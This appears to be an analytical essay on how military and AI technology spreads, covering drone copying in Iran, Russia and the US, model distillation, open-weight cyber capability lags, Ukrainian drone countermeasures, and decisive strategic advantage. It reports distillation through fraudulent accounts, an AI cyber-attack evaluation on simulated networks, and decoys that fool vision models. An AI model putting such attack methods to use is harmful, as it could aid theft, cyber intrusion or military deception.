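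Iran's copy of the RQ-170, an American stealth drone, shows the limits of copying captured equipment. Iran obtained an RQ-170 in December 2011 and displayed a copy in 2014. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that it described as based on the RQ-170. So Iran had copied the shape well enough to fly it, but there is little public evidence that it reproduced the sensors or radar-absorbing materials. Captured equipment can also be useful without being copied. Ruzic reports that Russian specialists examined captured Bumblebee drones, praised their components and warned that the technology would prove effective.

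Published research can spread an idea quickly even when the inventor holds back the details. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release. Several companies also followed OpenAI's first "reasoning" model with their own within months, partly because they knew the approach worked.

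### Horowitz and the Gillis on imitation

In 2018 Horowitz forecast that military AI would spread fast if what armies need turns out to be close to what civilian companies sell, because companies trade abroad, competitors copy them for profit and many researchers publish their work. The first country to use an application would then soon lose its lead. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* compares this to the contest over steel, chemicals and electricity around 1900, which involved many countries at once. Horowitz thought that armies with systems of similar quality might then compete on quantity. He also expected rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Israel, to be keen on machines that could do soldiers' work.

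The other forecast is about software that only armed forces want. A program that coordinates a whole battle has no close civilian equivalent, and even ordinary image recognition needs protection against deception and hacking before an army can rely on it. Leads in this kind of software would last longer, and the competition would stay mostly among the United States, China and Russia.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, are much more doubtful about imitation. They argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves time or money. Scholars had generally assumed that a rising state benefits from research the leader has already paid for, which Gilli and Gilli call the "advantage of backwardness". Imperial Germany built a rival to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, but China has struggled to match American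 stealth fighters.

The Gillis explain part of the reason in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019). Every part of a modern fighter has to work almost perfectly, and a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in an aircraft with one engine. If that were the risk on each flight, 100 fighters flying 200 times a year would have about 20 engine failures. Much of the knowledge needed to avoid them is tacit, so engineers learn it by doing and can't fully write it down. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote the former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". In The Washington Post, the Gillis similarly argued against officials who feared that China could gain military dominance through theft.

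The dates fit their argument. Germany's first equivalent of the *Dreadnought* entered service less than three years after the original. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and initially used Russian engines. But two cases can't establish a trend, and German industry before 1914 was much closer to Britain's than Chinese aerospace was to America's in 2005. China has since built at least 200 J-20s, so complexity delayed China but didn't stop it. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a congressional commission in 2014, credits China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing combined with foreign components and technology, some of it stolen. Theft seems to help most once a country has factories good enough to use what it steals.

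Horowitz and the Gillis agree that stealth is unusually hard to copy, but Horowitz calls it an outlier, while the Gillis use it as a main case. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) similarly criticizes the Gillis' argument as strong for very complex weapons but weaker for simpler ones such as cruise missiles. One-way attack drones are simpler still. If the engine fails on 5% of flights, the owner loses 5% of the drones and no pilots, so the owner can accept a much worse engine than a crewed aircraft would need.

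### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. The copier sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The copier doesn't need the stronger model's parameters, so ordinary paid access is enough. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of sending Claude millions of requests from thousands of fraudulent accounts (Elbaum 2026, *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*).

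Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, thinks distillation very likely explains much of China's recent progress. He cites a 2023 Stanford project that started with Meta's Llama model and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model. He says the project copied Llama for $600, against $82,000 to train the original, but the $600 came on top of the $82,000. Distillation was cheap because Meta had already paid for most of the training.

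DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. Epoch AI reports that these models kept most of R1's skill at competition mathematics but much less of its ability to answer hard science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics test (MATH) | Science test (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the original | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
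| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Each question on the science test has four options, so the smallest model scored only a little above the 25 percent expected from guessing. If vision models behave the same way, distillation should suit drones, which need a few narrow skills and have little room for a processor. It would suit a planning assistant less well, because staff ask it about many subjects.

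Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a company needs to match a rival across a broad range of tasks severalfold. That is probably not enough for a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power. If distillation cut the requirement to a third, the company would still have less than a third of what it needed. It would also have to do its own trial-and-error training, and the leading company could keep its best model private.

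### How far behind the copies are

Most of the best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. Several groups have measured how long these models take to match the best closed ones, whose owners keep the parameters secret. Epoch AI's figures for general capability use its Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. The first cyber figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in mid-2026.

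| Comparison | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
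| Open-weight and closed models, cyber ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran models on the 32-step network attack that Claude Mythos Preview had already completed. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. Open-weight models had trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because it used a different measure and a newer model, GLM-5.3.

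The true gap may be larger than these numbers. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber operations when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

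All of these figures also describe past lags. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview. If they can't, the next lag could be much longer than seven months.

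More importantly, a model's lag is different from a force's lag, which also depends on how long each side takes to field the model:

lead in the field = model lag + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

If the leader has a model 4 months before its rival but needs 24 months to put it into service, while the rival needs 18, the rival's troops get the model 2 months earlier (4 + 18 − 24 = −2). If the leader had the model 7 months before its rival, its troops would get it one month earlier. Halving the leader's fielding time would add 12 months to its lead.

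Even in a good case like Project Maven, fielding can take more than a year. Claude was used in the Iran war about 15 months after Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks. By then, according to Epoch AI's estimates, anyone could download a model as good as the best Claude available when Palantir made the announcement. Palantir could update its version in the meantime, but a rival could also update its own.

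The model itself would also be cheap for a rival to run. AISI estimates that using 100 million tokens on the simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that rate, the 20 billion tokens Maven used on its busiest day would cost about $9,200. Secure computers would add to the bill, and prices depend on the kind of work, but a small country could still afford it. Maven's 179 data sources, the links between them and staff who know how to use them would be far harder to reproduce. Horowitz's fast-spreading case therefore describes the language model quite well, while the Gillis' argument fits the system around it better.

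### The Shahed-136 in Iran, Russia and the United States

The Shahed-136 is about 3.5 metres long, with a propeller at the back and a roughly 50-kilogram warhead in the nose. Iran built it largely from parts that were easy to get, including commercial electronics and a copy of a small German aircraft engine. It flies at around 180 km/h to coordinates that its crew enters before launch.

| Date | Event | Months since first attack |
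|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | A drone identified as a Shahed-136 hits the tanker *Mercer Street* off Oman and kills two crew members | 0 |
| September 2022 | Ukraine recovers the wreckage of one with the Russian name Geran-2 | 14 |
| July 2023 | Investigators examine wreckage of Russian-made versions | 24 |
| Mid-2025 | Ukraine reports a version with a camera and an Nvidia Jetson computer | About 47 |
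| July 2025 | The Pentagon displays LUCAS, the American copy | 48 |
| December 2025 | The first American squadron forms in the Middle East | 53 |
| February 2026 | American forces use LUCAS against Iran | 55 |

Russia first bought finished drones from Iran. In late 2022 the two countries agreed that Russia would make them at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan, and leaked plans set a target of 6,000 by September 2025. Workers started with Iranian kits and then took over more of the production, so Russia could launch drones while it was still learning to build them. Iran provided the design, along with some know-how that Russia could not have gotten from a captured drone.

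Ukrainian intelligence estimated that the factory made about 5,760 drones in the first nine months of 2024, or 640 a month, and that Russian output reached about 2,700 a month in 2025. If the second figure applies to September 2025, output doubled roughly every eight months. The estimates come from Russia's enemy, but the increase in launches over the same period supports a rise on this scale.

Russia also changed the design by fitting antennas that resist jamming, and some versions carry a 90-kilogram warhead, which reduces their range. A camera and an onboard computer could also give the drone terminal guidance, as Horowitz had suggested in an interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk. The Jetson computer is a commercial part, so this upgrade didn't require a breakthrough by Russian chipmakers. But a few pieces of wreckage don't show how many drones have the upgrade or how well it works.

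The United States already made much more complex aircraft than the Geran-2, yet it took longer than Russia to produce its own version. LUCAS, the American version, reached a squadron 39 months after Ukraine found the first Geran-2, whereas Russian-made versions were in use within ten months. American engineers could surely have built one earlier, but until 2022 the Pentagon saw little need for a slow, cheap drone that hits fixed targets, since it had cruise missiles. This supports the Gillis' earlier point about terrorist groups, that failure to adopt a technology may reflect a lack of motive.

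The Shahed drone is evidence against the Gillis' claim that imitation has become harder, but it is consistent with their explanation. Russia and the United States could copy it because it is simple and its owner can accept some failures. Their copies are not evidence that Iran could copy a modern fighter.

### Lessons shared among states and armed groups

Russia looks to its partners for parts and labor as well as designs. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea trade battlefield lessons, develop systems together and help one another evade sanctions. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build Shahed-type drones at Alabuga.

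The workers could matter more to North Korea than a set of drawings would. They would see how the factory fits parts, checks quality and deals with faults, the kind of tacit knowledge that the Gillis think makes advanced weapons hard to copy. This knowledge is easier to learn in a drone factory than in an engine plant. It is less clear how many workers have gone, or whether they will do skilled work.

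The evidence that lessons from Ukraine reach Iran's allies is weaker. Kempkey and colleagues write that Iran used those lessons in systems it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Their source dates from November 2022, only two months after the first Shahed wreckage was found in Ukraine, so it can hardly document much of that process. The Houthis had also displayed a similar drone in March 2021, before Russia had any. Iran clearly passes weapons to armed groups, but the claim that experience in Ukraine improved those weapons needs later evidence.

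Mexican drug cartels have expanded their use of drones without a state supplier of this kind. Kempkey and colleagues count 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. From 2021 onwards the number of attacks doubled about every 10 or 11 months, which is close to the pace at which some wartime factories increased output. In July 2025 news outlets reported that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. This training can't explain the earlier growth, but it would give the cartels skills that are hard to learn from a video.

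Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill has spread from war zones to such groups, but AI knowledge has not yet. Terminal guidance could change this, because a cartel that can buy a guidance module would have less need to send people to Ukraine for pilot training.

### What export controls can delay

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. These controls most affect work that needs very large numbers of chips. Elbaum puts the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about three-quarters and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one. The gap between individual companies can be wider. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI.

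Less computing power means fewer experiments, smaller training runs and fewer copies of a model in use at once. Epoch AI thinks the computing gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. After that, the forecast is much less certain. Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent computers abroad, though Elbaum doubts that renting can replace large data centres at home.

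Controls do much less to stop a weapon that needs one small chip. Russia's Lancet, a one-way attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000, uses smuggled Nvidia Jetson modules to recognise targets. Ruzic cites trackers that counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. Even if each of those drones had a Jetson, the modules would have fitted in a van, whereas the largest new AI data centres will need millions of chips. Sanctions still had some effect. Ruzic reports that interrupted supplies forced the Lancet's makers to find substitutes and accept lower quality.

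Chip controls also can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, or stop a paying customer from saving a closed model's answers. Elbaum would therefore give the Pentagon early access to new models and pay companies to delay public release. A recent executive order already sets up voluntary government access up to 30 days before release. The full 30 days would add one month to the lead in the field under the formula. Elbaum wants a longer window, but that would cost the companies sales and might help foreign competitors who don't wait.

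*You Can't Stockpile AI* (Dotterrer, 2026), published in March by the Modern War Institute at West Point, starts from the view that American advantages in AI may not last as long as earlier ones. Dotterrer writes that the article was inspired by a discussion in which AI researchers suggested that a few leading companies could no longer hoard most of the important ideas. According to Guava News' *AI Military Advantage* (2026), the article claims that computing power, talent and rapid application now matter more than ideas.

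The evidence that computing power slows the spread is good for frontier models but much weaker for drones, which need little of it. Talent also favours the United States for now. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs, and that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. But researchers can leave and take their tacit knowledge with them, and export controls on chips don't prevent that.

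Speed of fielding is the part of the claim that armies can influence most, and the United States can't count on being the fastest. Horowitz told Schneider he worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs while their government was slow to adopt them. He suggested that China might get the technology later and still put it to use faster.

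## How countermeasures wear down an early advantage

A force that uses a weapon sooner also reveals it to the enemy sooner. Enemy specialists can then examine the wreckage, record the radio signals and start work on a countermeasure. The drone war in Ukraine is the best record of how long countermeasures take, because both armies have been through this cycle several times since 2022.

### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

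Ukrainian volunteers began turning racing drones into weapons in 2022, and by the end of 2023 both armies flew these first-person-view (FPV) drones in large numbers. The drones' weak point was the radio link. In May 2023 RUSI researchers estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all types a month and that Russian electronic warfare was a major cause.

Most early FPVs used the same few radio bands as hobby drones, so a small jammer tuned to those bands could protect a vehicle or a trench. Drone makers moved to other bands, the enemy built jammers to cover those too, and the makers moved again. Changing bands may require only a different radio module, so each round can take just weeks. In a Hudson Institute study, Kasapoglu counts modular design among the foundations of Ukraine's drone force. According to Steckler, units have also lowered the resolution of their drones' video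 to make the drones harder to detect.

CNAS (2024) judged in February 2024 that electronic warfare was the most effective way to stop drones, although both armies were also trying wire nets, drones that attacked other drones, and software for finding the pilots. In March, Ukrainian specialists showed a captured Russian FPV drone whose pilot had controlled it through a fibre-optic cable, so no jammer could stop it. The cable also keeps the link working behind hills, where a radio signal fails. But the spool adds a kilogram or more, and the cable can snag or break.

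Russia first used these drones in large numbers in its own Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had seized in August 2024. Over the following winter, the drones attacked the main Ukrainian supply road, and Ukraine withdrew from most of the area in March 2025. Russia also had far more troops there, so the drones don't fully explain the withdrawal.

Jamming didn't work against the cable, so most countermeasures were physical. Both armies hung nets over supply roads and gave soldiers shotguns. They also kept hunting the pilots.

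| Change | First clear use | In large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV drones | 2022 | 2023 |
| Small jammers on vehicles and in trenches | 2023 | Late 2023 to early 2024 |
| Changes of frequency | 2023 | Continuous since then |
| Fibre-optic control | March 2024 (Russia) | From August 2024 |
| Onboard guidance | March 2024 (Ukraine) | From September 2025 |
| Interceptor drones | Mid-2024, against scout drones | Mid-2025, against Shaheds |
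| Net tunnels over roads | Early 2025 | During 2025 |

The dates are approximate because armies rarely announce a first use. The large changes in the contest between drones and defences came roughly six months to a year apart. Clark and colleagues write that electronic warfare, communication networks, flight profiles and payloads change over weeks rather than years. That pace fits new frequencies and software better than the switch to fibre-optic cable.

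The clearest hit-rate figures are for the Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. Dan Patt, one of Clark's co-authors, told Congress in March 2024 that the shell hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adjusted its jamming. At roughly $100,000 a shell, the cost per hit would have risen from about $140,000 to $1.7 million. A Ukrainian assessment reported by The Washington Post also found that the success rate fell below 10%, but over several months of 2023.

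RUSI researchers estimated in February 2025 that 60–80% of first-person-view (FPV) drones failed to reach their target. They also found that small drones accounted for roughly two-thirds of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment. ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, an interview with the analyst Rob Lee, puts drones' share of casualties in the war at 80%. Countermeasures stop most drones, but both armies launch so many that the rest still do most of the damage.

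### An advance that arrives after its answer

A simple calculation shows why the time between turns matters so much. It is only an illustration. Suppose an enemy needs a time c to counter an advance after first meeting it, and the force that made the advance needs a time f, counted from the same day, to give it to every unit. Then:

time in full use = c − f

| Invented case | Time until countered (c) | Time to reach the whole force (f) | Time in full use |
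|---|---|---|---|
| Fast force | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Slow force | 6 weeks | 2 years | None |

In the second case, the enemy has a countermeasure 98 weeks before the last unit gets the advance. If the advance spreads at a steady rate, the slow force has equipped about 6% of its units after six weeks, and its total benefit equals little more than one day of use by the whole force. The fast force gets the equivalent of five weeks, almost 30 times as much.

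A slow force can avoid this by hiding the weapon until every unit has it, so that the enemy's six weeks begin only after the two years are over. Some critics of the British attack at Flers thought the army should have done this with its tanks. But a weapon hidden for two years is untested against a real enemy and may fail in combat. Secrecy is also hard to keep when the parts and software are commercial, because a rival may think of the same weapon.

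Most countermeasures only reduce a weapon's effect, but the formula assumes they eliminate it. A force can also gain by choosing changes that are hard to counter. Fibre-optic cable took longer to introduce than a new frequency but has stayed useful for much longer.

### The Hudson study's claim about learning

Clark and colleagues build a theory of military advantage on this kind of contest. They claim that a force which adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with more firepower and better equipment. They call their method "Adaptation in Contact", and it has three steps:

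1. Fighting and intelligence work produce data about the enemy.
2. Engineers and soldiers use the data to change tactics, software and equipment.
3. The force tests the changes and spreads them before the enemy can react.

In this account, the advantage comes more from changing the whole force between battles than from deciding faster during them, because a clever decision helps only the unit that made it and the enemy may soon learn to counter it.

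The argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that rivals share the same basic technology, so nobody can rely on a better weapon for long, as Clark argues in *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, an interview on the podcast From the Crow's Nest. The second is that a force has to face a thinking opponent to learn which changes hurt it.

The study's best example is the Black Sea, where Ukrainian teams used data from each attack to change the hulls, payloads and autonomy of their sea drones. This small force kept Russia's fleet out of open water. The Week's *A killer robot revolution* credits Ukrainian sea drones with sinking or damaging at least 19 warships. Faster learning was not Ukraine's only advantage, since it also had anti-ship missiles, which sank the Russian flagship in April 2022.

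The evidence for a decisive win is weaker on land. Clark told the podcast that Ukraine first held off a much larger army by adapting faster, but that Russia then began to keep up and the war reached a stalemate. According to the Lowy Institute, Ukraine was also quicker at first to attack targets after finding them, but Russia caught up. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a US Army War College article, uses a term from biology, the Red Queen effect, for contests in which rivals have to keep changing just to hold their position. Faster learning probably saved Ukraine from defeat but has not won it the war. To win outright, a force would have to stay well ahead of its enemy in learning, and neither side has done that on land in Ukraine.

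The study is more convincing about what slows the United States down. It attributes weeks of delay to American rules on reviewing classified information, months to those on moving money and years to those on formal approvals. If an enemy needs six weeks to counter a change, waiting a few months for money is enough to lose the whole benefit. Clark and his co-authors also have a practical interest in reforming these rules, since they developed the work with DARPA and are advising the Pentagon on what to buy.

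### Whether faster learning would help in a short war

The study's claim is about repeated engagements, so it should weaken when a war allows only a few. Here is another illustration with invented numbers. One side starts with twice the combat power of the other. The stronger side improves by 5% in each round of fighting and adaptation, and the weaker side by 10%. The number of rounds until they are equal is:

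ln 2 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 15

If a round takes two weeks, the weaker side needs about 30 weeks to catch up. In a war of 38 days, the length of the main American campaign against Iran, the weaker side would complete two rounds and still face an opponent about 1.8 times as strong. But if both sides could finish a round in three days, the 15 rounds needed to catch up would take 45 days. A software update or a new jamming setting might spread that fast, but a new drone would not.

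Even this is optimistic for the weaker side, because it leaves out losses. An army that takes heavy losses in the first two weeks may have too few experienced people left to learn anything. In *Military Adaptation in War*, Murray (2009) concludes from history that most armed forces try to impose their pre-war ideas on the war they are fighting and change only after great losses. A short war might end after they have taken those losses but before they improve.

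Clark argued on the podcast that armed forces can learn from contact short of combat. He said China learns from its aggressive moves short of war, which show how the United States and its partners respond, and that American forces should also treat every such encounter as a chance to learn. This would help with some things, such as recognising a radar, but peacetime behaviour is an incomplete guide because armed forces keep some of their radio and radar settings for wartime so that nobody can study them in advance.

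Clark warns that China has stockpiled long-range missiles and may have no backup plan if the United States finds a way to counter them. China might not need a backup plan if the missiles did enough damage in the first week, but the length of a war is hard to predict. Russia expected a short war in 2022 and has now been fighting for more than four years. Clark thinks a war over Taiwan could also drag on if the island kept fighting.

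### The cost of shooting down a cheap drone

A defence can work and still be too expensive to keep up. Iran's Shahed-136 costs about $35,000, according to The Week, while the Patriot and THAAD interceptors that American forces used in the 2026 war cost $4 million to $12 million each. Defenders shot down most of the drones, but repeated attacks badly depleted their interceptor stocks. One drone that reached a base in Kuwait killed six American service members.

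The Week's comparison needs care because THAAD is built to stop ballistic missiles and can't hit a low-flying drone. Patriot can hit both, so each Patriot interceptor a crew fires at a drone leaves one fewer for the missiles that no cheaper weapon can stop. This limited supply may matter more than the cost. A $4 million interceptor is worth its price if it saves a large radar, but Lockheed Martin delivered only about 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, and Russia has launched about that many long-range drones in a single night.

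Attackers can also use decoys to strain air defences. CNAS noted in 2024 that Russia used one-way attack drones partly to deplete Ukraine's air-defence missiles and locate the launchers. Later that year, Russia began sending cheap plywood and foam decoys alongside real attack drones, so Ukrainian crews had to decide which to shoot at.

A cheaper interceptor changes the cost calculation even if it often misses. The hit rates in the next table are invented, but the prices are roughly right.

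| Defence | Price per shot | Assumed hit rate | Cost per drone stopped | Compared with a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | 90% | $4.4 million | 127 times as much |
| Merops interceptor drone | $15,000 | 50% | $30,000 | Slightly less |
| Small Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 | 25% | $10,000 | Less than a third |

At about $15,000 each, the 13,000 Merops interceptors that the US Army bought at the start of the war would have cost about $195 million, roughly as much as 49 Patriots at $4 million each. Ukraine had already tested the system in combat, and American forces then used it against Iran's Shaheds. The United States knew about Merops before the war but had not bought enough, so its forces used up expensive missiles in the meantime.

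American forces had gone through a slower version of this off Yemen. Clark told From the Crow's Nest that they first fired large numbers of high-end weapons at Houthi drones and missiles, then learned to use jamming, guns and cheaper weapons. He considers the later defence sustainable.

Interceptor drones have a short range, so defenders need many teams, each with a radar or other sensors to find targets. Russia has also begun to counter them with its jet-powered Shahed, which is hard for a small propeller drone to catch. But the jet engine makes the Shahed more expensive, so interceptors have raised the attacker's costs even when they miss. Total spending on drone defence is still growing. The Cipher Brief forecast that the United States would spend around $7.5 billion on counter-drone systems in 2026, and the Pentagon has asked for nearly twice that for 2027.

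### Fooling the software

Some countermeasures target AI itself. Steckler lists inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat, all of which Russian or Ukrainian forces have used to deceive enemy surveillance. Most of these tricks are older than AI and also work on people. Other tricks exploit the way software recognises things. In 2023 Russia began covering parked bombers with car tyres. An American military technology official said in 2024 that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft.

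Ukraine attacked several of Russia's bomber bases with first-person-view (FPV) drones in June 2025. Ukrainian officials said they had trained the drones' software on old Soviet bombers in a museum. The drones destroyed or damaged a number of aircraft, but people were steering many of the drones by video, so the attack doesn't show whether the software could recognise aircraft with tyres on them.

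Decoys do the most harm when strikes are scarce, as they were in Iran, where aircraft and munitions limited the campaign more than target processing did. Suppose an enemy has 10 real launchers and puts out 40 decoys. If the software can't tell them apart, only one strike in five hits a real launcher. If better software keeps 9 of the launchers and rejects 32 of the decoys, 17 targets remain. Just over half of the strikes then hit real launchers, but the rest are still wasted.

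Deception is more dangerous when many drones run the same model, because a decoy that fools one will probably fool a thousand, whereas human crews differ in what they notice. Engineers can copy a corrected model to every drone as easily as they copied the original, but they first have to notice the mistake, collect new pictures and retrain the model. A more direct countermeasure is to destroy the infrastructure that holds an enemy's data. Steckler includes this in the "counter-AI warfare" that Chinese troops are reportedly practising.

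### Whether drones have revolutionised war

Scholars disagree about the overall effect of this adaptation. Biddle (2023), in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, calls the changes evolutionary. According to a summary by Columbia University's Saltzman Institute, he argues that how armies use their technology often matters more than the technology itself, and that both sides had already adapted in ways that greatly reduced the net effect of new equipment. The outcomes therefore looked much like those of the world wars. Tank losses fit this view. Russia lost a large part of its tank fleet in the first year and a half of the war, but Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of that year.

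Biddle wrote before most of the drones arrived. By the official count, Ukraine made five times as many in 2025 as in 2023, so his evidence can't settle what effect drones have in such numbers.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) make a more specific argument about drones. They describe air warfare since the 1960s as a contest between hiders and finders, in which aircraft try to avoid detection and air defences try to detect them. They then test three common claims against the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh:

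- Drones favour the attacker. They answer that drones are vulnerable to electronic warfare and air defences.
- Drones help weak states catch up. They answer, as Gilli and Gilli had in 2016, that drones need costly support and skilled operators.
- Drones will end close combat. They answer that ground forces can still hide, so skill in fighting on the ground still matters.

They add that an outside power could restore the balance in such a war by giving its ally air defences, jammers and skilled operators, so countermeasures can spread between countries as weapons do.

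Their study covers drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms, and its argument has held up well for those. Lawfare applies the argument to Ukraine and quotes a Ukrainian pilot who put the chance of Russian defences shooting down the Gray Eagle, a large American drone, at 90%. The argument fits FPVs only partly. Jamming stops many of them, as it predicts, but the point about costly support applies much less to them.

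By contrast, Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the trends in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs. The best evidence for this is how differently armies now behave near the front. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* reports that vehicle movement is difficult or impossible within 15 kilometres of the front line. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains that an army has to gather troops to take or hold ground, but cheap drones kill troops who gather, so units have to spread out, come together briefly to attack and spread out again.

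Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Ukraine's use of drones plausibly counts as a revolution under Krepinevich's definition, because Ukraine has combined them with new tactics and a separate branch to use them. Biddle looks for a sharp break in the outcomes of war, and his case is stronger because the front has moved slowly. The 15-kilometre zone is a big change, but it mostly helps the defender, so it also supports Calcara and his co-authors' view that drones don't favour attack.

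Other sceptics doubt that the changes will decide wars. War Room (2026), an Army War College journal, argues that drones have added new tactics without affecting strategic outcomes. In War on the Rocks, Salinas and LeVay, who are revising some of their earlier views, cite an argument by historians that medieval cavalry dominated because disciplined infantry had disappeared. Drones could likewise look stronger than they are because neither Russia nor Ukraine can control the air or break through with armour.

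The best evidence that drones can also help an attacker is from February 2026, when Ukraine retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* attributes this largely to Ukraine's growing drone operations. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukrainian forces first gained local dominance with drones near Pokrovske and then counter-attacked. But Russian units had just lost access to Starlink, the satellite internet service many of them relied on, and the Institute for the Study of War thought Ukraine was taking advantage of that. The retaken land was about 0.2% of what Russia occupied.

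## How large a lead must be to shift the balance

Russia and Ukraine have usually been within about a year of each other in drone technology, so each has had time to counter the other's advances. An army decades ahead of its enemy might win before the enemy could adapt. Some researchers expect AI to speed up science and engineering so much that a lead of months would create a technological gap of decades. If they are right, a state only months ahead could gain a decisive advantage, meaning a military lead large enough to defeat any rival with acceptable losses.

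### Kokotajlo's argument for short leads

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argues that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress speeds up that much, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead at the earlier pace.

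To express how lopsided such a war would be, he borrows the Elo ratings that chess players use. For a side with an advantage of d points:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

Under the Elo formula, a 400-point advantage gives a 91% chance of winning. One estimate puts Germany in 1939 about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, but that gap is a guess, and the odds calculated from it depend on that guess.

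He also has to explain how anyone could stay ahead. A company or government project could use everything its rivals publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. In his scenario, the leading AI project starts one year ahead and is still six months ahead midway through, which he equates to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. The right figure is 5 to 50 years, since half a year at 10 times the normal pace is 5 years. Six months would reach his 30-year mark only if progress ran at 60 times the normal pace.

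He later found a bigger mistake himself, writing in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 a year. The rival is three years behind. If research speeds up tenfold, the rival needs less than four months to find them. The lead is a tenth as long in time, but each month brings ten times as much progress, so the gap between their technologies is unchanged.

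Faster progress makes a lead more valuable only if the lead in ideas also grows. That requires the leader to produce much of the progress itself and keep it secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rival speeds up almost as much. Kokotajlo now calls his original argument wrong, but he still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough if the leader could keep it. He also guesses that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start could gain a decisive advantage.

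### The wars behind the 30-year figure

Kokotajlo's clearest example is ships. He writes that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that one ship of a new type could defeat an entire fleet of the old. On 8 March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* came fairly close to showing this when it destroyed two wooden Union warships. But the Union's own ironclad, the *Monitor*, arrived that night and fought it to a draw the next day. Generations of weapons are often 30 years apart, but one major power is very rarely 30 years ahead of another. Kokotajlo accepts that the leading powers of the industrial age always kept one another in check.

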